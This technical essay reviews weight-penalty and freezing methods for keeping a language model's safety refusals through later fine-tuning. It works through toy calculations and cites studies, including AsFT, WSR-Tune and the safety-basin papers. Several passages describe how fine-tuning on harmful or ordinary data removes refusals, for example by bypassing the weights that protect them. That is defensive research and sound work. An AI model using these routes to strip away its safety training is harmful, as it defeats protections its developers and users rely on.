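Training almost always estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is the true slope g plus some noise σ. SI uses this estimate both to move the weight and to calculate the credit. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of η, the credit for a step is η(g + σ)², but the correct value is η·g·(g + σ). On average, the credit is too large by η times the average of σ².

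Suppose the true slope of the loss along some weight is zero throughout training, but half the batches give a slope of +1 and half give −1. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step moves the weight by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the current batch's loss, which adds 0.01 to its credit. After 1,000 steps the weight has a credit of 10, even though moving it has not changed the true loss.

Zenke and colleagues knew that noise would inflate the credits and corrected for it with a smaller c. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) showed that this inflation is most of what SI measures. In its experiments, the noise part of the summed credits was five to six times as large as the rest. Benzing built two variants to test which part makes SI effective. One removes the bias by estimating the slope from a second, independent batch. The other keeps only the bias by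 multiplying each weight's movement by pure noise, and it should fail if the original reasoning is right.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | CIFAR-10/100, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, noise bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, noise bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |

(Average test accuracy over all tasks at the end, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points.)

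The bias-only version matched SI on the first benchmark and slightly beat it on the second, while removing the bias lowered accuracy by one to two points. This is good evidence that the original explanation for SI's success is wrong. The unbiased credits still have some value, since the unbiased version reached 96.3% on permuted MNIST in Benzing's tests, while a penalty with equal stiffness for every weight reached only 88%.

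Benzing's explanation of why the noise helps depends on the optimiser. Like Zenke and colleagues, Benzing trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the square root of v, a running average of that weight's squared gradients. When noise dominates, the credit for a step is therefore roughly a squared gradient divided by √v. The squared gradients average about v, so the accumulated credit is roughly proportional to √v, and v is a common approximation to the Fisher. On permuted MNIST, the correlation between SI's importances and √v was almost 1. On the first CIFAR task it was about 0.9, and on later tasks it dropped because the penalty disturbed the training path. It recovered when Benzing weakened the penalty.

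So SI, as people usually run it, approximates the square root of the empirical Fisher, the shortcut that Kunstner, Balles and Hennig distrust. Benzing argues that the empirical Fisher is a reasonable substitute for the Fisher when the network already classifies most training examples correctly and confidently. The peer-reviewed version, *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2022), keeps the same conclusions. In both versions, Benzing finds that a third method, memory aware synapses, which rates a weight by how strongly the network's outputs respond to it, also approximates the square root of the Fisher.

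Taking the square root narrows the gap between stiff and loose weights. The two example weights in the previous section had Fisher values 400 times apart, but their square roots are only 20 times apart. If SI and EWC protected the first weight equally, SI would therefore hold the second 20 times more firmly. That might be useful, since the EWC paper suggests that the method may be over-confident that some weights are unimportant. But Benzing offers no general theoretical reason to prefer the root, and the accuracies in the table are too close to show which works better.

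The result depends on how the earlier training was run. Larger batches have less gradient noise. When Benzing raised the batch size from 256 to 2,048, SI's accuracy on the CIFAR benchmark dropped to 70.0%, while a method that computes √v directly and corrects for large batches stayed at 74.4%. Under plain gradient descent, SI's credit is a sum of squared gradients without the square root, which may overweight the early part of training. Nobody seems to have checked how much of this carries over to language models.

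Dividing by squared movement, which the exact case depends on, also had very little effect on permuted MNIST. Both teams set ξ to 0.1 there, and Benzing found that ξ made up nearly all of the denominator. With that ξ, a weight that moved 0.1 would get only 9% of its proper importance in the noiseless quadratic case, because its squared movement is 0.01.

### Weights that did not move

If a weight did not move during the earlier training, every term in its credit is zero, and so is its importance, however much the old behaviour depends on it. The new training can then move that weight without any penalty from SI.

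Suppose a model refuses a harmful request only if the product of two weights is close to 1, with old loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The first weight, w₁, represents recognising that the request is harmful, and pretraining has already set it to 1. Alignment trains only w₂, which connects recognition to refusal, and moves it from 0 to 1. SI correctly gives w₂ an importance of ½, but it gives w₁ zero because w₁ did not move. Setting w₁ to 0 would raise the old loss from 0 to 0.5 without changing the SI penalty. The curvature at the anchor is 1 for both weights, so a penalty based on curvature would increase by the full 0.5.

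This rarely arises in continual learning benchmarks, because the first task usually starts from random weights and trains all of them. Safety alignment starts from a model that can already read, reason and recognise most kinds of harm. Refusing a request uses those abilities, but alignment does not have to build them, so it may leave many of the weights they depend on unchanged.

How many weights change depends on the type of training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning, including methods developers use for alignment, changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights and left the rest effectively unchanged. This held across seven algorithms and ten models, and the changed weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. Supervised training on example replies may change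 far more weights. A similar preprint, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that it leaves only about 5% to 15% unchanged, but this figure needs confirmation.

Synaptic intelligence probably misses fewer important weights in practice than its formula implies, because training is noisy. If a weight fluctuates from batch to batch, the fluctuations add to its importance score even if it ends where it started, but a weight that is never updated scores zero. Alignment by low-rank adaptation is the extreme case, since it freezes all the original weights and they all score zero.

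Developers could also track SI's credit during pretraining, so that weights learned then are credited too. But that credit would be for predicting text in general. SI also sums credit over training steps, and pretraining takes vastly more steps than alignment, so the credit from pretraining could easily far exceed the credit from alignment.

### Needing a record of the alignment run

EWC can start from a finished model, given some prompts that represent the old behaviour, but SI can't, because its credits depend on the gradient and movement at each step, and the final weights do not contain that history. The developer has to decide before alignment begins to keep the running totals, which takes at least two extra numbers per weight.

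A company that aligns a model and then fine-tunes it for customers could do this. Someone who downloads an open-weight model could not, unless the developer also published the importances. Rerunning the alignment is rarely an option, because the original data are typically inaccessible even for open-weight models, as *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) points out. *GR-SAP* generates substitute safety data from the model, but this would not recover the training path. One could collect credits while training the finished model a little further on such data, but the loss would already be low, so nearly all the credit would come from noise. If Benzing is right, the result would be a roundabout estimate of the square root of the Fisher.

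No published test of SI on a language model's safety behaviour appears to exist. Alssum and colleagues adapted six continual learning methods to the problem, including EWC but not SI.

The nearest evidence concerns memorization. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 90 combinations of methods for training a language model on 100 small sets of questions and answers, one after another, without keeping earlier examples. SI and online EWC were the two weight penalties tested. The weakest combinations were dropped after 10, 20 and 50 tasks, and no method used alone, including SI, reached the 50-task stage. After all 100 tasks, plain sequential training retained 1.2% of the answers, the best single method 8.1%, and the best combination 34.9%. That combination included a weight penalty, but the largest gains came from replaying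 examples the model had generated itself and from merging each task's low-rank update into the weights. Remembering thousands of unrelated answers differs from keeping one general habit of refusal, and the later data in these tests was not chosen to undo the earlier training.

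## How far the weights can move before the quadratic fails

EWC and SI compute their importances differently, but both penalties grow with the square of the displacement. For EWC, this quadratic form assumes that the anchor is a minimum of the old loss and that the weights stay close to it. The faster the curvature changes as the weights move, the closer they have to stay.

### The Taylor remainder

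Pick one direction in weight space and move a distance r along it. Let h be the curvature of the old loss in that direction at the anchor, and M the fastest rate at which this curvature changes along the way. If the anchor is a minimum, the quadratic estimate of the rise in loss is ½hr², and Taylor's theorem limits how wrong it can be:

$$\Big|\,\text{true rise} - \tfrac{1}{2} h r^2\,\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{6} M r^3$$

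When r doubles, the estimate grows fourfold and the limit on its error grows eightfold. The error is at most Mr/(3h) times the estimate, so it stays within 10% of the estimate out to r = 0.3h/M. This distance is the radius of validity for a 10% tolerance, and it differs from one direction to another. A direction that is nearly flat at the anchor has a small h, so it gets a weak penalty and, unless its curvature also changes slowly, a short radius.

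For the loss ½(w² − 1)² from the derivation of EWC, moving the weight from its anchor at w = 1 to 1 + δ raises the loss by exactly 2δ² + 2δ³ + ½δ⁴. EWC keeps only the first term, so at δ = 2 the penalty is 8, while the loss actually rises by 32.

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives the rise in a form with no error term:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) = \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \bar H\,\delta, \qquad \bar H = 2\int_0^1 (1-t)\,H(\theta^*+t\delta)\,dt$$

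Here H̄ is the Hessian averaged along the straight line from the anchor to the new weights, with points nearer the anchor counting more. EWC drops the slope term and replaces this average with an estimate of the Hessian at the anchor.

### Where the quadratic is exact

For one family of models the radius is unlimited. Suppose training changes only the last layer of a network. The earlier layers turn each input x into a fixed list of numbers φ(x), called its features, and the last layer outputs a weighted sum of them. Moving the last layer's weights by δ changes the output by δᵀφ(x). If the model fitted the old data and the loss is half the squared error, the old loss rises by the average of ½(δᵀφ(x))², or

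$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma\,\delta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{old}}}\big[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top\big]$$

The curvature Σ does not depend on the weights, so M is zero and the quadratic holds at any distance. Störk compared the quadratic formula with measured forgetting on 160 random pairs of small tasks, and they agreed to machine precision. On handwritten digits with frozen random features, the correlation between predicted and measured forgetting was 0.999. The formula requires the whole matrix Σ, so a diagonal penalty can still be wrong here.

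The agreement weakens when training changes the features too. In shallow networks trained end to end, the correlation between measured forgetting and the forgetting predicted from the anchor's curvature was still 0.93 to 0.95 at moderate learning rates. In deeper networks, it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Using H̄ instead restored the correlation to 1.00 at every depth. This supports the algebra, but H̄ depends on the final weights and on the old loss along the path to them, so a trainer can use it to explain forgetting afterwards but cannot compute it before training and build it into a penalty.

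Störk counts LoRA among the settings where features stay frozen. That seems too optimistic for language models, because LoRA usually changes matrices throughout the network, and a change in one layer alters the features that every later layer receives. Language models also train on log-probabilities instead of squared errors, and the curvature of a log-probability can change greatly as the weights move.

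### A confident refusal

Suppose a model has only one weight, the margin m, which is the natural logarithm of the odds that it refuses a harmful request rather than answering it. The model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and its loss on an example refusal is log(1 + e^(−m)). Alignment training starts at m = 0, where the model refuses half the time, and stops at m = 6, where it refuses 99.75% of the time, so the anchor is 6.

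The Fisher value at the anchor is the probability of refusing times the probability of answering, or 0.00247. If new training moves the margin to −6, where the model almost always answers, the old loss rises by 6.0. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is ½ × 0.00247 × 12² = 0.18, about 1/34 of that rise. SI divides the fall in the loss during alignment training, 0.691, by the squared movement of 36 (with ξ = 0), which gives an importance of 0.0192. Its penalty at c = 1 is therefore 2.76, a little under half the true rise.

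| New margin | Chance of refusing | True rise in old loss | EWC penalty (λ = 1) | SI penalty (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0042 | 0.0012 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.016 | 0.0049 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.12 | 0.020 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.044 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 2.12 | 0.079 | 1.23 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 6.00 | 0.18 | 2.76 |

As the margin m falls back toward 0, where training began, SI's penalty is too large. It is exact at 0 and too small beyond it. EWC's penalty is too small everywhere. At large margins the loss is close to e^(−m), whose derivatives are all the same size. The bound M on the third derivative is therefore about equal to the curvature h, and the quadratic's error reaches 10% once the margin has moved just under 0.3. At m = 5.7 the model still refuses 99.67% of the time, so EWC's curvature term is accurate only over a range in which the model's behaviour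 hardly changes.

EWC also omits the slope of the loss, which is never zero at a finite margin because the loss keeps falling as m grows. When m moves from 6 to 5, the slope adds 0.0025 to the loss, twice the EWC penalty. For the move to −6, including the slope would raise the estimate only from 0.18 to 0.21, so the main error over long distances comes from the change in curvature.

A larger λ does not fix this. Setting λ to 34 makes the EWC penalty correct at −6, but then the penalty for the small, nearly harmless move from 6 to 4 is 0.17, about ten times the true rise of 0.016.

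More alignment training makes EWC's error worse. When a behaviour is well learned, small changes in the weights barely change its probability, so the loss is nearly flat at the anchor. EWC's penalty for moving to a margin of −6 would be 1.8 if alignment had stopped at a margin of 3, but only 0.006 if it had continued to 10, although the old loss rises by about 6 in both cases. SI's penalty falls much less, from 5.8 to 1.8.

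The usual ways of computing the Fisher can make the error larger. The slope of the log-probability is 0.0025 on a sampled refusal and has magnitude 0.9975 on a sampled answer, which occurs about once in 400 draws. Nearly all of the Fisher value of 0.00247 comes from that rare draw. A set of 100 samples will miss it 78% of the time and give an estimate of 0.000006. The empirical Fisher uses the refusals in the training data, so it gives 0.000006 every time. The penalty for losing the refusal entirely is then 0.0004.

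In a real model, the Fisher is an average over many prompts. A borderline request, on which the model is undecided, has a curvature of 0.25, a hundred times that of the confident refusal, so borderline requests dominate the average. They protect the confident refusals only to the extent that both depend on the same weights. The margin also depends on billions of weights instead of being a single weight, and each may need to move only slightly to change the margin by 12. If the margin is linear in the weights, even the full Fisher matrix gives the same penalty of 0.18, however small the weight changes that produce this shift. So a small displacement satisfies the premise only if the outputs also change little.

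### An anchor between two objectives

Developers train chat models to be both helpful and safe, so the final weights are a compromise. At a minimum of the combined loss, the gradients of the two losses cancel, but neither has to be zero.

In a model with one weight, suppose the safety loss is ½(w − 1)² and the helpfulness loss is ½w². Training on the sum stops at w = 0.5, where the safety loss has a slope of −0.5. If a customer's data then moves the weight to 0.4, the safety loss rises by 0.055, but a penalty based on its curvature is only 0.005. A customer's harmless examples may well resemble the helpfulness data, in which case they push the weight in this direction. The quadratic penalty leaves out the slope, so it is the same for a move to 0.4 as for a move to 0.6, which would make the model safer.

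Even the developer's training loss may not be at a minimum. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, accept that trained models probably stop where the gradient is small but not zero, and that some directions still lead downhill. They argue that a random change to the weights is very unlikely to follow any of them. That argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which follows a gradient.

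### Plateaus and sudden drops

The safety of real models does not change quadratically with distance from the original weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured safety in four older open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They moved the weights in random directions, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

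In all four models, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at its original level for some distance and then jumped, almost like a step. The altered models still wrote fluently where ASR was high, so the jump was not just a sign that the models had stopped working. Peng and colleagues called the flat region the "safety basin" and found that the aligned weights are not always its safest point. Without its system prompt, Vicuna became safer after a slight random change to its weights, so its anchor was not a local minimum of ASR.

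A quadratic penalty rises smoothly as soon as the weights move. But ASR is a pass/fail score, so it can jump even when the underlying loss is smooth. In the margin example, a model that always gives its likelier reply would refuse at every margin above 0 and answer at every margin below it, even though the loss changes gradually. When Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, pass/fail scores showed flat basins with steep edges, while a likelihood-based score was smooth. They think a threshold doesn't fully explain the basins, because altered models reworded their refusals but still refused. The margin example can explain that too, if the margin between wordings is small and the margin between refusing and answering is large.

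A model's safety along random directions is a poor guide to its safety after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues scored each basin by the average safety of the models within a fixed range, and Llama-2 scored 85.3 out of 100 to Vicuna's 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate on the full set of 520 requests was 85.2% for Llama-2, only four points below Vicuna's 89.2%.

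Chen and colleagues found that random noise reaches the edge of Qwen2.5-7B's basin at a length of about 251. The official long-context version of the model lies 152 away, and safety held up about as well in that direction as in random ones. One pass of training over Alpaca moved the weights by 3.14 at the higher of two learning rates, but the basin was narrower in that kind of direction. A run on harmful examples moved them by 0.071. When Chen and colleagues extended a harmful direction to the lengths they had used for random noise, refusals collapsed quickly, while maths, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

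They also prove a limit on how much any fine-tuning can lower a model's score, provided whoever runs the model adds random noise to its weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, the guarantee holds up to a distance of about 0.01, but even the shortest fine-tuning run they measured moved the weights seven times as far. A radius that is safe in every direction therefore seems too small for training.

One response is to widen the basin during pretraining. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small 127-million-weight model while adding noise to the weights at every step. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on the original text from 2.97 to 3.37 for the model trained with noise, and from 2.94 to 3.49 for an ordinary model.

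### Directions that leave the safe region

The radius depends so much on direction that controlling which way the weights move may be more useful than controlling how far. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the alignment direction as a model's weights after alignment minus its weights before. They measured how far they could move three models along this direction before safety failed, and compared that with the distance along the direction produced by fine-tuning on harmful data.

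| Model | Limit along the alignment direction | Limit along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues describe the safe region as a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and thin in others. Their method, AsFT, penalizes the part of the displacement perpendicular to the alignment direction and leaves movement along it free. They tested it with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly news articles to sort by topic. With 10% harmful examples mixed in, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% after AsFT, with the same accuracy on the news task. With 20% harmful examples, ASR was 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% after AsFT. On Llama-3-8B, with 10% harmful examples, AsFT reduced ASR from 73.6% to 15.2%.

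The explanation is less well supported than the results. Yang and colleagues note that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006 (0 is exactly perpendicular). But their random directions were also nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of 0.0085. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any update would be, including one from harmless data, so the penalty may restrain nearly everything the new training does. They also tried penalising only movement along the alignment direction, and ASR stayed high. This is expected, because that penalty leaves almost all the other directions free, so the result does little to show that the perpendicular directions are specifically harmful.

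Limiting distance alone worked less well than AsFT. Lisa, which alternates between safety and customer data while holding the weights near a reference point, averaged 14.5% over the same range of harmful shares, against 4.1% for AsFT and 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. AsFT does need the weights from before alignment. When Yang and colleagues estimated the harmful directions from harmful data instead, average ASR over runs of different sizes was 9.0%, against 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

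### Keeping the weights close

With harmless data, staying near the anchor can work well even without knowing which directions are dangerous. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that careless training settings cause much of the damage that people attribute to harmless data. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured attack success rate (ASR) by searching for refusal phrases. Choosing better learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes cut ASR from 16.0% to 4.6% on Dolly and from 18.5% to 8.1% on Alpaca. Across their runs, ASR rose as the fine-tuned weights moved farther from the original weights.

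They then kept a running average of the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

η is the share of the old average kept at each step. With averaging, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca. On a general test of instruction-following, the averaged models scored 4.33 on Dolly and 5.38 on Alpaca, compared with 4.46 and 4.98 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the ten obedience examples from the 2023 experiments, averaging cut ASR from 45.8% to 0%.

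The formula does not fully explain these gains. The experimental set-up gives η as 0.1, but a comparison of settings gives the same 2.7% for η = 0.25. Even at 0.25, the last three steps make up 98% of the average, so the average would be almost identical to the current weights. Something else must be limiting how far the weights move, perhaps the average feeding back into training. If each step mixed in some of the original weights, the method would amount to a quadratic penalty with equal stiffness for every weight.

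But a uniform quadratic penalty barely helped when Kim and colleagues tried it. ASR was 14.4% on Dolly and unchanged on Alpaca, and instruction-following got worse on both. The effect of such a penalty depends heavily on its strength, so one result per dataset is not enough to rule it out. Averaging also protected less against prompts designed to get around refusals. On one set of these prompts, ASR fell only from 57.5% to 37.3% for Llama-2 and from 83.1% to 70.6% for Qwen2.5-3B.

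The low attack success rate after averaging supports an important part of the local view, that good solutions to harmless tasks often exist near the anchor and refusals mostly survive there. If training stays that close, the penalty doesn't need to estimate the loss accurately further out. This is a reason to keep the weights near the anchor, but it isn't evidence that the quadratic estimates the loss well at larger displacements. Apart from the ten obedience examples, the result also comes from customers' data that nobody chose in order to remove refusals.

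## Why weights rated unimportant can still carry safety behaviour

Keeping the weights near the anchor does not protect refusals if the penalty is weakest on the weights that refusals depend on. That can happen when weights interact, when the Fisher value is a poor estimate of the curvature of the old loss, or when the examples used to compute it leave out some of the behaviour to be kept.

### Weights that act together

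Suppose a thousand weights affect the model only through their sum, and each has a Fisher value of 0.001. Changing any one of them has the same effect as changing any other, so every entry of the full Fisher matrix is 0.001, including the entries off the diagonal. Now suppose training raises each weight by 0.01. The diagonal and full estimates of the rise in the old loss are

$$\text{diagonal: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01^2 = 0.00005 \qquad \text{full: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.001 \times (1000\times 0.01)^2 = 0.05$$

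The full estimate is a thousand times larger than the diagonal one. If only one weight moved, both formulas would give the same tiny penalty, so examining weights one at a time does not reveal the problem.

The diagonal penalty then allows a large rise in the old loss for a small fall in the new loss. Suppose the new loss falls with a slope of 0.00001 along each of the thousand weights. With λ = 1, each weight moves 0.01 before the penalty balances that slope. By then the new loss has fallen by 0.0001 and the old loss has risen by 0.05. With the full matrix, each weight would move only 0.00001.

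The diagonal approximation is most accurate for random noise, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to test the Fisher in their Atari agents. If each weight moves by 0.01 up or down at random, most of the changes cancel in the sum, and the old loss rises by 0.00005 on average, exactly the diagonal estimate. But if the new loss depends on the same sum, it has the same slope along every weight, so gradient descent moves all thousand weights by the same amount in the same direction, and their changes add up.

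Raising λ to 1,000 would correct the penalty for that joint move but overcharge a thousandfold for moving one weight alone.

LoRA moves many weights together. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes 16.8 million weights using 8,192 adjustable numbers, so the weights in a row or column move in fixed proportion to one another.

### Keeping the interactions within a layer

A partial repair uses the structure of a layer. For one example, the slope of the loss along the weight in row i and column j of a layer is the product of two numbers: the j-th input to the layer, a_j, and the slope of the loss along the layer's i-th output, g_i. Weights that share an input or an output therefore have related slopes. The Kronecker-factored approximation keeps two small matrices per layer, A = E[aaᵀ] for the inputs and G = E[ggᵀ] for the output slopes, and treats a and g as statistically independent.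 If training changes the layer's weight matrix by Δ, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta^\top G\,\Delta\,A\right)$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the full Fisher matrix has about 281 trillion entries. A and G together have 33.6 million, twice the number of weights in the layer.

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, used this approximation in place of EWC's diagonal. Their network kept more than 90% accuracy over a sequence of 50 permuted-digit tasks, substantially better than related methods. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains that the extra entries capture how weights within a layer vary together, so the approximation follows the loss landscape more accurately.

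Estimates made layer by layer still omit interactions between layers. If the thousand weights sit in ten layers of a hundred each, an estimate that is perfect within every layer gives 0.005 for the joint move, which is a hundred times the diagonal estimate but still ten times too small. Refusing a request probably involves many layers, since the model has to process the request, detect the harm and then produce a refusal, so the underestimate could be large in a language model.

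### How trainers compute the Fisher

Even the diagonal entries can be wrong, because most trainers use a shortcut to compute them. Van de Ven compared the common methods.

The exact Fisher covers every possible output, the sampled Fisher draws one output per input, and the empirical Fisher uses the training label. The batched Fisher also uses training labels, but it squares the combined slope of a whole batch of examples. If two examples give slopes of +1 and −1 along a weight, the average squared slope is 1, but the combined slope is 0 and so is its square. The batched Fisher would rate that weight unimportant even though both examples depend on it.

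Van de Ven suspects that the batched version spread because PyTorch, a library for training networks, returns only the combined slope of a batch. Two popular continual-learning libraries use the batched version, so it is probably the most common one in the literature.

| How the trainer computes the Fisher | Split CIFAR-10 accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old examples | 84.91% | 972 s |
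| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled outputs | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched (128 examples) | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 s |

(Average accuracy over five tasks at the end of training, for the best λ in each case. Standard errors are 0.65 to 0.77 points with a penalty and 1.34 without.)

The exact Fisher scored 1.6 points higher than the empirical Fisher, a gap of roughly one and a half standard errors. That seems like weak support for van de Ven's claim that the exact versions are substantially better. On an easier benchmark with handwritten digits, all five versions reached about 99%, against 85% with no penalty. A crude Fisher evidently gives most of the benefit on tasks like these, once the trainer has retuned λ for it.

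That reassurance may not carry over to refusals. These classifiers choose between two classes per task, so the exact version needs only two gradients per example. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, which makes the exact version impractical and leaves the sampled and empirical versions. Those two differ little when the model is often unsure, but for a confident refusal they can differ by a factor of about 400, as in the one-weight example of the previous section.

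When computing time is short, van de Ven recommends calculating the Fisher information exactly on fewer old examples, since 500 did nearly as well as all of them. Any 500 will do for photographs of two known classes, but the choice of examples matters a lot for harmful requests.

### Requests missing from the sample

The Fisher is an average over the sample that stands in for the old data. If the sample contains several kinds of request, and a share p_c of it is of kind c, then the importance of weight i is

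$$F_i = \sum_c p_c\,F_i^{(c)}$$

where F_i^(c) is the Fisher value computed on requests of kind c alone. Suppose a weight matters only for refusing one kind of request, and its Fisher value on those requests is 0.25. If they make up 1% of the sample, the weight's importance is 0.0025. If they are absent, it is zero, and so is the penalty at any λ. The full Fisher matrix would be no better, because it comes from the same sample.

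The effect of a gap in the sample depends on how much different refusals rely on the same weights. If one mechanism handles nearly all of them, a few hundred examples could protect them all. But if refusing in Finnish or late in a long conversation relies on separate weights, a sample of short English requests would leave those refusals unprotected.

### Freezing as an infinite penalty

One way to test whether importance scores find the right weights is to freeze the weights rated most important and train the rest. This is equivalent to an infinite penalty on the first group and no penalty on the second. The frozen weights have zero displacement, so the Taylor expansion cannot be at fault for them. If refusals disappear anyway, no finite penalty on the same weights alone would have preserved them.

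Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusals in Llama-2-7B-chat. They used 128 pairs of prompts and replies to score each weight by the size of its value multiplied by the slope of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They ranked the weights separately by their scores on refusals and on ordinary instructions.

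Deleting the weights that ranked highest for safety destroyed the model's refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. Many of the weights most important for refusals are therefore also important for general tasks. Wei and colleagues then deleted only weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary instructions. In one such run, deleting 2.4% of the weights raised the attack success rate to 92% and left accuracy at 51%. They concluded that safety-specific weights make up only about 3% of the model.

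If so few weights carry the refusals, freezing them should preserve the refusals while restricting little of the model. Wei and colleagues froze increasing shares of the highest-ranked safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on examples from Alpaca. They call this a fine-tuning attack, although the Alpaca data are harmless.

| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 examples | ASR after 100 examples |
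|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 100 examples, freezing nearly half of the model made no difference, and freezing two thirds lowered ASR by five points. (These rates are much higher than the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found for the same model after training on Alpaca. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success and used different requests, so the comparison that counts is the one within the table.)

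Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old safety mechanism. This could happen in a toy model where the margin between refusing and answering is w₁ − w₂, with w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 0. Their score multiplies by the weight's own value, so w₂ scores zero and is left free to change. Raising it to 12 brings the margin to −6, and the model answers nearly every harmful request although w₁ is still 6. The Fisher would rate both weights equally here, because the margin is equally sensitive to both, so some of the failure in the table may come from the particular score Wei and colleagues used.

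But the Fisher has the same kind of gap for weights that affect the margin only when they change together. Suppose the margin is 6 − uv, and u and v are both zero at the anchor. Changing either weight alone does nothing, so both have a Fisher value of zero, as does the off-diagonal entry between them. Moving both to 3.5 brings the margin to −6.25. Estimates made from slopes at the anchor can't detect a route like this, because it is not yet in use there.

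Freezing helped much more in a later study than it did for Wei and colleagues. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt. The average was 53.8% without freezing, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen, and 18.4% with 50% frozen. The two studies' set-ups differ in too many ways to say why freezing helped more in the later one.

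Kim and colleagues argue that the problem is freezing individual weights at all, because each layer spreads its safety information over many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, records the inputs that each layer receives on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals, finds the directions along which those inputs vary most, and rewrites the layer's weights in terms of those directions. It then freezes the coordinates with the steepest slopes on the safety data. The directions come, in effect, from the matrix A of the Kronecker-factored approximation.

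The thousand-weight example shows why this can work. In coordinates where one axis follows the sum of the weights, the Fisher's only nonzero entry is a 1 on the diagonal for that axis. The diagonal approximation is then exact, and freezing that one coordinate protects the behaviour completely.

On the Llama-2-7B comparison above, freezing 10% in the new coordinates gave an average ASR of 14.7%, lower than freezing half of the original weights. The new coordinates helped less in a second test, on Llama-2-7B-Chat with maths problems. ASR was 20.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with WSR-Tune, while maths accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Most of the improvement in that test came from freezing important weights, and only a little from changing the coordinates. Still, freezing 1% of the new coordinates did about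 as well as freezing 10%, as expected if safety is concentrated in a few of them.

Freezing poorly chosen weights can be worse than freezing none. In the same study, SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes neurons it identifies as critical to safety, ended at 54.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 9.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Each method had its own learning rate, so the freezing may not be the whole cause of the difference.

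### Refusals that survive but stop working

If fine-tuning bypasses the refusal mechanism, the mechanism itself may survive. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues conclude in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025; peer-reviewed version 2026) that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weight space and does not erase it.

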